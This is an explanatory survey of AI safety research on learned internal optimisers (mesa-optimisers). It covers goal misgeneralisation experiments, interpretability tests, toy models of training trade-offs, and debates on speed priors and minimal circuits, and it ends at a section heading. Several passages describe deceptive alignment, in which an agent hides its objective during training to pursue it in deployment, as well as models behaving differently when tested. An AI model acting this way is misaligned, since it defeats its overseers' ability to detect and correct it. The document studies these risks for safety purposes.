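# Can Network Design Keep Internal Optimisers from Forming? The Proposals and the Evidence

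## What an internal optimiser is and how one could be recognised

An internal optimiser is a process inside a trained neural network that searches over options and selects among them by a criterion of its own. One would arise if training happened to settle on a network that carries out a search, without anyone programming it to. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and warned that its criterion may differ from the one the developers trained for. Developers could try to correct the criterion. They could also try to keep the search from forming by limiting a network's depth, memory or computing time, narrowing its tasks, shortening the horizon of its rewards, or building in a search by hand so that a learned one adds little.

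### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (the activations), combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training is a search over weights. Developers choose a cost function that measures how bad the outputs are, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a curve through data points. He also explains that developers hold back some data for testing because a network could simply memorise its training examples. The cost function constrains the outputs on the training data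 but leaves open how the network produces them.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. It has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass has a fixed number of consecutive steps. A recurrent network carries information, called its state, from one step to the next by feeding its hidden activations back into itself. It can run for as many steps as its operators allow.

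In reinforcement learning, the network (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Language models can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, which lets a transformer do some of the step-by-step computation that a single pass lacks.

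### The definition

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. Gradient descent qualifies, with weight settings as its search space; it is the base optimiser. Route-planning software qualifies too. If gradient descent produces a network that also qualifies, there are two optimisers and two objectives. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce:

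$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The left-hand formula describes training, which searches for weights whose behaviour scores well on the training objective. The right-hand formula describes the network running, when it chooses its behaviour by the internal objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. It assumes, as an idealisation, that the internal search always finds the best option. The difficulty is that $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the training formula, so any internal objective that produces good behaviour on the training data will satisfy that formula.

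"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to walk through mazes to a door, in a training set where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk competently to a red object.

An experiment has produced something close to this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where the red line lay on the way).

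This agent's behaviour does not establish that it has "reach yellow things" as an internal objective, because the definition concerns what goes on inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but only the person who designed it did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the internal objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from behaviour alone. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger applied the distinction to OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had selected for winning, with little search and no very coherent goal inside, even though it looked as though it was trying to win.

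### From heuristics to lasting goals

Researchers use the word "optimiser" for networks that differ a good deal, and the disputes are easier to follow with four cases kept apart.

The simplest mechanism is a learned heuristic, a rule fixed during training that maps situations to outputs without comparing options at run time. A few such rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

A network can also learn from its context, improving as examples or experience accumulate in its input while its weights stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues judged that the closest thing to an internal optimiser in the research of the time was recurrent networks trained on many reinforcement-learning tasks until they could work out an unfamiliar task as they went along. Such a network may be running an optimisation whose criterion is fit to the examples, and that criterion need not extend beyond the examples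 in its input.

A network that plans compares courses of action by their predicted results before it acts. Its goal can come from anywhere, including the user's instructions, and can change with the next instruction.

A network at the far end of the spectrum pursues the same internal objective across situations, for example in every maze, whatever the colour of the doors.

The safety worry is mainly about this last case, especially when it is combined with planning. Such an agent stays competent in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal, and its search can find effective actions that were never tested in training. Evidence that a network plans does not establish that it has a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

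An internal optimiser is stable if it keeps its mechanism and its objective across inputs and under further training. If the red-seeking agent is not stable, its developers can correct it by adding some blue doors and training again. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, called deceptive alignment, in which that remedy fails. An agent can walk to corner A, which training rewards, or to corner B, which better meets its internal objective. It has two training episodes and then three in deployment. If it visits B during training, it is corrected and always goes to A afterwards. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and to B in deployment, but only once if it goes to B at the start.

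An agent has an incentive to hide its internal objective during training only if that objective counts later episodes, the agent can model the training process, and it expects the threat of correction to end. If all three conditions hold, the objective could "crystallize", meaning that it no longer affects behaviour in training, so training no longer changes it. An objective that stops at the end of the current episode gives no such incentive, which is much of the appeal of short-horizon rewards.

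### Tests and their blind spots

The oldest test is to change the situation and watch what the system does. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. To learn whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, assigned its highest values to standing at the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

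They also proposed a formal criterion, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if assuming an agent pursuing some reward predicts the path taken better than assuming an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong square was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The computation becomes intractable in large environments. More importantly, the criterion still scores behaviour, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

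Such results also depend heavily on how varied the training data is. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved agents' performance, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication of the coin experiment, found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. And an agent might pass a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

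Another test is to give the network more time before it acts, which should help an unfinished search but do little for a fixed rule. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this test to a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent solves more levels when the researchers force it to stand still for a few steps at the start. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) attributes part of a similar gain to fewer premature pushes. These results are decent evidence that the computation unfolds over time, but weaker evidence of search, because a process that only spreads information across the board, square by square, would also benefit from extra steps. The test also doesn't show what criterion a search would use to choose between options.

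To look inside a network, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property (the position of a box, the next move) from the network's activations. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold "leftover" information that later layers never use. A powerful probe may also work out the property itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe more complex than the network could learn a function that the network could not.

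Anyone who uses a probe to look for a plan in a model's activations has to check that the probe isn't working out the plan itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, walk through grids to a goal square, and tried to decode its upcoming moves from its activations. Their probe had to output all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. They also varied the probe's size, because a probe that was solving the maze should do consistently better as it got bigger. Bigger probes did not do consistently better. Using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best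 result for getting the first five moves all correct was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning. Chance is about 0.1%, but that comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because routes through open grids contain long straight runs that are easier to guess. The activations therefore contain some information about the route, but at best an imprecise plan.

Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. In the most common kind, activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output shifts as their hypothesis predicts. Arghal and colleagues tried this with inputs that moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched all layers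 together, and only at the grid text or just before the answer. The information may be spread so widely that a local edit makes no difference, or the readable map may be a by-product. They leave open whether the map affects the model's choices.

Researchers disagree about how much a successful patch proves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the method supports "definitive causal claims", which seems too strong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says such claims assume that the patched components cover every causal route, that the patch activates no dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen measure reflects the property of interest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that existing methods handle backup components poorly, and that researchers have mostly chosen tasks because they are easy to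 study. A further problem for recognising internal optimisers is that a patch can show that a stored plan drives behaviour without showing whether the network reached the plan by comparing alternatives or by recall.

A correct reading of a program's parts can still mislead about the whole. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Hubinger the example of a program that finds the shortest path. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and its function "my_maximizer" actually minimises. A tool that revealed only the labels, and not the workings, would report that the program looks for the longest path.

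### Mixtures of heuristics and search

Some researchers doubt that the category fits real networks. In their view, a network that faces a planning problem will contain a dense stack of shortcuts rather than a distinct search module. Some of these shortcuts will approximate a step of search, prune options before anything compares them, or skip to an answer that a longer search would have reached. If they are right, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether such a network is an optimiser.

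People are an awkward case in this way. Filan said he spends much of his time on something like autopilot. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would take too much computation, and suggested that a person might run on heuristics and occasionally revise them by careful planning. He still counted humans as internal optimisers, though not as central examples. The language model in the grid study also looks mixed. It solved every maze in which it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

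Hubinger and colleagues conceded from the start that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists. The objection makes their framework less precise, and it means a preventive design could hope only to make a network search less and over a narrower range, not to eliminate search. Researchers can still compare networks by how many alternatives they consider, how far ahead they look, and whether they apply the same criterion when the situation changes.

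The evidence on these questions includes theoretical arguments about which conditions, such as varied tasks or a bias towards short descriptions, should lead training to favour search, and mathematical results on what a network of bounded depth can compute. In controlled experiments, researchers vary recurrence and memory, train networks to learn from context, or shorten the reward horizon. Others examine the internals of trained game-playing agents and language models to look for plans. Some observations also come from deployed models and from newer designs in which more of the computation is hidden.

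## Arguments about what training selects for

Training will produce an internal optimiser only if a network that searches scores better than one that follows fixed rules and gradient descent can find it. Hubinger and colleagues studied the problem theoretically, partly because they expected internal optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### Work done in training and at run time

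Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, with one bit for each time a search halves the set of candidates. If one policy in a thousand plays a game acceptably, finding one takes about ten bits, because ten halvings divide the set by 1,024. Gradient descent doesn't work by halving a set. In the discussion after this part of the paper was posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, readers settled on counting its bits by dividing the number of all possible weight settings by the number that do at least as well as the trained one, then taking the logarithm.

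A given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimisation. The base optimiser can supply them by finely tuning rules during training, or the trained network can supply them when it chooses its actions. Developers at the time used far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favoured rules. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, and the best programs for those games ran a human-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues attributed this to the variety of positions, because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while a rule fixed in training has to work in every position that might come up.

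### A toy model of the trade-off

They turned this into a small model. An environment contains $N$ different situations, or instances, and each needs its own policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation in total. To build a network that can do $x$ bits of optimisation at run time, training must spend $f(x)$ of those bits. The remaining $P - f(x)$ go into tuning the policy, and because no two instances share a policy, each receives only a share of $1/N$. The run-time search, by contrast, works on whichever instance the network is facing, so every instance gets all $x$ bits. Training then settles on

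$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

Each extra bit of run-time search adds one bit of optimisation to every instance but removes $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning from it, so the best $x$ is where $f'(x) = N$, unless the budget runs out first.

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. Suppose, for illustration, that $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Then $f'(x) = 2x$, so $x^* = N/2$ until $x^*$ reaches 100, at which point the search uses up the whole budget.

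| Instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without an internal optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, nearly all the optimisation comes from training, and an internal optimiser adds only 0.25%. With a hundred, it adds 25%. With a thousand, the formula $N/2$ gives 500 bits of search, but that would require 250,000 bits of optimisation from training, so search is limited to 100 bits. Each instance then gets ten times as much optimisation as tuning alone would provide.

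As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, the assumptions behind this are questionable. The least realistic is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. A rule against leaving the queen undefended helps in a huge number of chess positions, so each instance can benefit from much more of the training than $P/N$ suggests. $N$ is also vague. If an environment's details are random but its broad layout never changes, the number of instances depends on the level of detail at which one counts them.

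The model further assumes that the cost of building a search does not depend on $N$. One reader of the forum version called this "blatantly false". Useful search procedures contain knowledge about their domain. For example, finding the longest path is hard in an arbitrary network of roads but easy if the roads never loop back, and a procedure that relies on the absence of loops is useless elsewhere. An author replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser, and agreed to weaken "independent" to "relatively independent". The assumption matters a good deal because, if the cost were proportional to $N$ (say $Nx^2/100$, which matches the example at $N = 100$), the best $x$ would stay at 50 up to $N = 400$ and then fall. The search would still supply a growing share of the total, but greater variety would no longer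 increase the amount of search.

The model also treats a bit of search as equal in value to a bit of tuning. The same reader pointed out that search generalises well only if the system can identify its options, predict their results and judge how good those results would be. Chess programs search using the exact rules of the game, but a network's learned model of the world may be inaccurate.

These objections rest on a disagreement about whether heuristics are always enough. The critic thought a large enough bundle of them could reach any level of performance. Another reader offered a game as a counterexample. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. Because the function is designed to leave no usable pattern, a player seemingly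 has to try the possible continuations. If the game always starts from an empty string, a player could memorise all 1,024 sequences of moves, but a random starting string rules this out. The critic conceded the case and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, a category he admitted he couldn't define. The direction of the effect in the toy model therefore remains plausible, but there is no way to tell how much variety is enough.

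### Predictions for particular designs

Hubinger and colleagues expect several features besides variety to matter. Some follow from the same trade-off, and others from a second argument, about compression. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler to describe than the long list of actions it generates. Their example is a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A procedure that solves any maze has a much shorter description than a list of every turn. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even though it used only one maze.

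| Design feature | Predicted effect on internal optimisers | Reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader tasks | More likely | A search adapts to each new case | Simplicity pressure can favour search even on a single task |
| Larger model capacity | More likely | The network can represent more algorithms, search among them | A small network has to compress, which also favours search |
| Stronger simplicity bias | More likely | A search is a compressed policy | The simplest internal objectives are often the wrong ones |
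| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Training gains by working out answers in advance | An optimiser that forms anyway is more likely to pursue a proxy |
| State carried between steps | More likely | The network can store partial results and continue | Memory that lasted across episodes would go further still |
| Hard-coded optimisation | Less likely | A learned search adds less to performance | A learned objective may still fail in new situations |
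| Training by local search | Less likely, if a search needs many parts before it helps | Each small change has to improve performance | Training can sometimes get past stretches without improvement |
| Tasks that require modelling people | More likely | Machinery that predicts planners could also plan | Text written by people may have the same effect |

The entry on local search concerns what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small steps, and a partly built search procedure may be no better than none. The toy model leaves this out, but a fixed overhead can represent it. If any search needs 2,500 bits before it does anything useful, the 25-bit advantage in the example with 100 instances disappears, and search has an advantage only in more varied environments. The size of this overhead in real networks is unknown. It could be small if the parts of a search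 are useful separately, for instance if a network first learns to predict the results of its actions for some other reason.

More capacity can raise or lower the risk that a network becomes an optimiser. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimiser, however large it is. Recurrent networks can run a wide range of computations, which makes a learned search more plausible. Shrinking a network doesn't necessarily lower the risk, because a small network can't store many separate rules and may learn a search instead. It may also be unable to represent the training objective accurately, so any internal objective it has would only approximate it.

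In hard-coded optimisation, developers write the search themselves and train a network only to supply the objective. For example, a planner might choose actions by the reward that a trained network predicts for them. Developers then know where the objective is, and can train it directly on what they care about instead of rewarding any behaviour that looks right. However, the finished system is still an optimiser, and the training data do not determine what the reward predictor will do in unfamiliar situations.

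Modelling people is hard to avoid in practice. To predict what someone will do, a network may have to reproduce something like that person's planning, and it could then reuse that machinery for its own choices. One reader objected that such a network would contain an optimiser without being one. An author replied that if the machinery is entirely internal, the network can use it for either prediction or action. Hubinger and colleagues add that a good model of people helps with any data that people produced. Language models learn from human writing on nearly every subject, so their training combines human-produced data with a very wide range of tasks.

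Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections and weight sharing among the ways developers impose simplicity. A sparse network has few connections between its neurons, and a network with weight sharing uses the same weights in several places. Both leave less room for separately stored rules, so by the compression argument both may encourage a learned search. Researchers often favour sparse networks because they are easier to read. Making a network sparse for this reason may make an internal optimiser easier to find, but also more likely to form.

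The strength of the effect may depend on which connections remain. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained small networks to draw an image of a skull, a butterfly or an apple by computing a colour for each pixel. They measured compositional structure, meaning parts that each do one recognisable job, by the share of weights they could nudge while a vision-language model still recognised the object. When they removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and some reusable structure appeared. Three standard pruning methods, cutting to the same number of weights, scored zero on all three images. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each image and dropped quickly with more or fewer.

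The experiment weakens the step from "fewer connections" to "a simpler algorithm", since equally sparse networks differed greatly in how they were organised. It did not look for search, which would not help a network draw a fixed image. But a compact search procedure probably needs reusable parts, because it has to apply the same operation repeatedly. If so, the kind of sparsity that makes networks easier to understand is also the most concerning kind under the compression argument.

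### Narrow tasks and separate services

The most direct way to apply the toy model is to reduce $N$. Eric Drexler has proposed that developers build many AI services, each for a limited job, that together could do what a single general system could. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this approach might make internal optimisers less likely while remaining competitive with general systems.

The toy model gives a rough estimate of how much extra training separate services would need. If developers divide the 1,000 instances from the table and the training budget equally among 100 services, each service gets ten instances and 100 bits. Its best $x$ is 5, and the total per instance is $(100 - 25)/10 + 5 = 12.5$ bits, compared with 100 for the general system. To match the general system, each service would need 975 bits, which is nearly ten times as much training overall. The benefit is that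 only 5 of the 100 bits in each instance would come from run-time search, whereas all 100 do in the general system. Real services could share components and common rules, which would reduce the training they need. But a general system could use the same shared rules and would then need less search.

Narrowness is not sufficient either. Even though the maze example has only one instance, simplicity pressure alone could still produce a search. Something also has to divide a large job among the services and combine their results. If another trained network does this, it faces the varied situations that the separate services were meant to avoid.

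### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimiser?

Simplicity pressure favours search because it penalises long descriptions but not computation. An obvious remedy is to penalise computation. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a measure that does this for predicting sequences, because the standard theoretical measure of simplicity gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Alignment researchers now use "speed prior" loosely for any preference for solutions that need less computation.

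In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his word for an agent that makes good predictions because doing so serves its own ends, and that may stop making them when circumstances change. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output.

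Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain an internal optimiser, which he called a daemon. Suppose a circuit contains an agent that considers whether to predict well and concludes that it should. A circuit with that conclusion built in would need fewer gates and could never reach a different one, so the circuit containing the agent cannot be the smallest. Christiano did not have a proof. Nobody had defined a daemon precisely enough for one, and the agent's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient method could extract a smaller circuit, even if one existed.

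In the discussion, Wei Dai pointed out a gap in Christiano's argument, which led to a distinction between downstream and upstream daemons. A downstream daemon wants something unrelated to the training task and performs well as a means to it. An upstream daemon directly wants something that led to good performance in training, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. Christiano's argument that a smaller circuit could leave out the daemon's extra reasoning applies only to the downstream kind, because an upstream daemon has no such reasoning.

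A time penalty may even encourage upstream daemons, which is why Hubinger and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword". They compare training to human evolution, which gave people desires that take little computation to act on, such as wanting food and company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, training under a time penalty might save computation by giving an internal optimiser a convenient proxy in place of the real objective. The penalty would then make internal optimisers rarer, but those that did form would be less well aligned.

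Other readers proposed counterexamples. The smallest circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves in a game may have to contain a model of that opponent. A circuit that simulates arbitrary programs will simulate an agent if its input program is an agent. In these cases the agent seems to be part of the problem itself, and Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude them.

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless offered a broader version in 2019, as a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an internal optimiser of any kind. Evan Hubinger then argued against the narrower hope that minimal circuits would never be deceptive. A deceptive circuit behaves well in training and harmfully elsewhere. His argument has four steps.

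1. Take a set of tasks such as "here are some labelled images; label this new one". Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score on the whole set works by learning: it searches for a policy that fits the examples and then runs that policy.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the separate tasks:

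$$V_{\text{combined}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

4. The same circuit is therefore the smallest one that reaches the required score on the combined task. That task includes the case from step 2, so here is a single problem whose smallest solution is deceptive on some inputs.

The argument depends on the claim that the most efficient way to search for a policy does not necessarily find the most efficient policy, because the pressure for efficiency acts on the outer circuit that does the searching and not on the policy it finds.

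A reader noticed that the proof uses no fact about deception and would work for any property of a circuit. It shows only that a minimal circuit with a bad property on a set of tasks is also a minimal circuit for one combined task. The contentious parts are the first two assumptions, and critics attacked the first. They asked why a circuit would learn a policy when it could have the policy built in, if speed is all that matters. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write the right program, but that program would be faster if they could find it. In the extreme case, a giant lookup table could hold every answer in advance.

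Hubinger replied that every gate counts towards a circuit's size, and a lookup table needs too many gates to be the minimal circuit. For inputs of 100 bits, a complete table has $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$. He also expected learning to beat a table at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. With enough such functions, he thought, little could beat a procedure like gradient descent. A table can still be shallow, because a circuit can find an entry by halving the possibilities at each level. Its depth grows only with the number of input bits, to roughly 100 levels here, so a penalty on depth alone would allow the giant tables that a penalty on size rules out. The convex functions also count against the 2019 conjecture, at least for size, since a circuit that runs gradient descent is an optimiser.

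His critic still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. But a later comment under Christiano's post accepted Hubinger's argument as "a reasonably convincing negative answer" and raised the question of whether the search for small circuits had caused the deception or was "an innocent bystander". If the search had not caused the deception, developers might get the circuit to apply the same speed penalty to its own internal searches. For example, an evaluator who knows why the penalty matters could reject predictions that come from an unpenalised search. Nobody in that discussion claimed to know whether this would work at every level.

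### Combining speed with simplicity

A preference for speed alone leads to memorising the training data, which is useless on new inputs, so later proposals combine preferences for speed and simplicity. Most of these proposals are also meant to prevent only deceptive optimisers rather than all optimisers.

Three hypothetical programs show how the mixture could work. The first stores an approximation of the training objective and pursues it. The second stores only a very simple goal of its own; in every episode it works out afresh that it has to satisfy the training process, and what the training process wants. The third stores both objectives, along with a test for whether training has ended. The third is longer and slower than the first, so neither preference favours it. The second is shorter but slower. If each program pays its description length $K$ plus its running time $T$ at an exchange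 rate $\lambda$, the first beats the second when

$$\lambda\,(T_2 - T_1) > K_1 - K_2.$$

A high enough $\lambda$ thus favours the program that doesn't deceive. That program still searches, and its stored objective may still be a poor proxy. The comparison assumes that a program's planning machinery is separate from its goal, so that training could swap one goal for another. It also fails for a network with memory across episodes, which could do the deceptive reasoning once and reuse the result indefinitely.

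*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives arguments on both sides. A sharp speed penalty might "squeeze out" the additional thinking that deception requires. But with enough variety in the tasks and a large enough model, both speed and simplicity may favour networks that learn at run time, and Hubinger's counter-argument then applies again. *Deception I ain't got time for that* identifies a tension within simplicity itself, since simple functions (what a network computes) tend to generalise well, but simple programs (how the network computes them) may be more likely to be deceptive.

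Hubinger was sceptical for practical reasons too. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he considered how to get a network to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. He wrote that many additions to a simplicity preference helped, but that he had found none that worked without that preference. He also feared that performance would suffer. As developers enlarge a network, its errors on new data often fall, rise and then fall again, with the peak near the smallest network that can fit the training data exactly. A strong preference for less computation might lead training to that peak. A reader replied that the experiments showing this pattern vary the width of networks, which hardly changes the number of consecutive steps. The objection therefore applies more to a penalty on total computation than to one on depth.

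### Does ordinary training favour speed?

All of this assumes that training selects for faster computations, and it is hard to see why it would in a standard transformer. Each forward pass performs the same operations whatever the weights are. A network that reaches its answer in the third layer and copies it through the remaining forty runs no faster than one that needs every layer. Running time isn't part of the loss function, and gradient descent couldn't reduce it by changing the weights anyway.

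In a single pass, a transformer cannot perform a computation that needs more consecutive steps than it has layers, a limit that mathematical results on bounded depth make more exact. Hubinger and colleagues describe the requirement that all computation end when the network gives its output as an implicit penalty on time, and say that letting the network keep state can relax it. Within the depth limit, though, extra steps carry no direct penalty. They may carry an indirect one, because a computation that occupies many layers uses neurons that could have served other purposes, but this would affect a large set of heuristics as much as a long search.

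Some pressure towards speed comes from developers. On a fixed computing budget, doubling the number of steps a network takes in each episode halves the number of episodes it can learn from, so developers have a reason to keep networks shallow. They could also impose a speed bias by starting a recurrent network with very few steps and adding more only when its performance stalls. This would limit the number of steps, but it wouldn't make gradient descent favour faster computations within that limit.

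A theorem about minimal circuits would therefore have little bearing on networks as developers now train them, whatever its result. When Christiano posed the question, he said it mattered little in itself because almost all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity, for example through weight sharing. He valued it mainly as practice for harder problems.

### Networks as stores of precomputed answers

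Other researchers start from what deep learning normally does. Beren Millidge, in a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser takes each new problem and searches for the best answer to it. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved examples a function that turns problems into answers, and then applies the function. The learning is expensive, but it happens once, and every later use is cheap. In symbols, with $s$ for a situation, $a$ for an action and $U$ for how good the action is,

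$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(a, s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big).$$

The formula on the left describes a computation done separately for each situation. The one on the right describes training, where $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer $f_\phi(s_i)$ is from the example answer $a_i$. When the trained network runs, it only evaluates $f_\phi$.

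Suppose developers have a language model and a second model that scores its answers. They can have the language model write a hundred answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can train the language model on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation.

Millidge argues that almost all modern machine learning is amortised, including reinforcement learning without an explicit planner. When such an agent runs, it repeats and extends the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in training, rather than pursuing reward. The two kinds of optimiser should also fail differently, because a direct optimiser with enough computing time can arrive at an action unlike anything it did before, while an amortised one should mostly stay close to the behaviour in its training data. In the toy model's terms, Millidge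 expects $x$ to be small.

He claims that present networks make a large $x$ difficult. Tree search needs repetition and branching, but a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops. Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights, so a network that applied one search step twenty times in a single pass would have to learn and store the step twenty times, making $f(x)$ rise steeply. Recurrence and weight sharing across layers remove most of this duplication, because the network can learn the step once and reuse it. This is a more specific reason than general simplicity pressure to expect those designs to encourage search.

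Millidge says he is fairly uncertain and does not rule out internal optimisers. For some problems, the best way to produce the right answer may be to solve the problem directly, so training an amortised optimiser could create a direct one inside it. He cites evidence that language models can learn to fit linear regressions from examples in their input, possibly by an iterative method. A model could also spread a search across many forward passes by using its own written output, and a scratchpad or external memory would make this easier.

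His readers disagreed about how much follows from the distinction. One said that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the range of computations a network without loops can perform is "surprisingly large and rich". The same reader thought language models' skill at imitating purposeful people suggested that they do something close to search internally. Another replied that heuristics learned from so much data could produce the same behaviour. A third objection was that "amortised" describes how developers train a network, which does not settle what the network computes.

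Amortised networks also leave room for improvement, which the arguments for search depend on. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues treat the policy networks of reinforcement learning as amortised optimisers and note that mapping situations directly to actions can give worse policies than optimising in each situation. Where that gap is large, a network that refines its answer before acting would score better in training, if it has enough steps to do so. The size of the gap, and how much computation a given architecture needs to close it, have to be measured.

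## Mathematical limits on networks of bounded depth

A network that refines its answer before acting needs consecutive steps to do so, and a transformer has only a fixed number of them in each forward pass. Theorems from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, describe what a network with this limit cannot compute. Some AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to estimate how much reasoning a model could do before any of it has to appear in readable text.

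### Parallel and serial work

One person adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row. A team of 512 could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds. The team does just as many additions, but the longest chain in which each addition depends on the one before falls from 1,023 to ten. Some tasks seem harder to split up this way. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large number, and repeat this a thousand times. Nobody knows a general way to start the later squarings before the earlier ones are done.

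Transformers are good at work that can be done in parallel, because each layer processes every position in the text at once. But a result from layer 20 can only go to later layers, so it cannot return to layer 5 for more processing.

A chain of thought avoids this limit because each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer. In a standard transformer, only the written tokens pass from the top layers back to the bottom ones.

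### What circuits of fixed depth can compute

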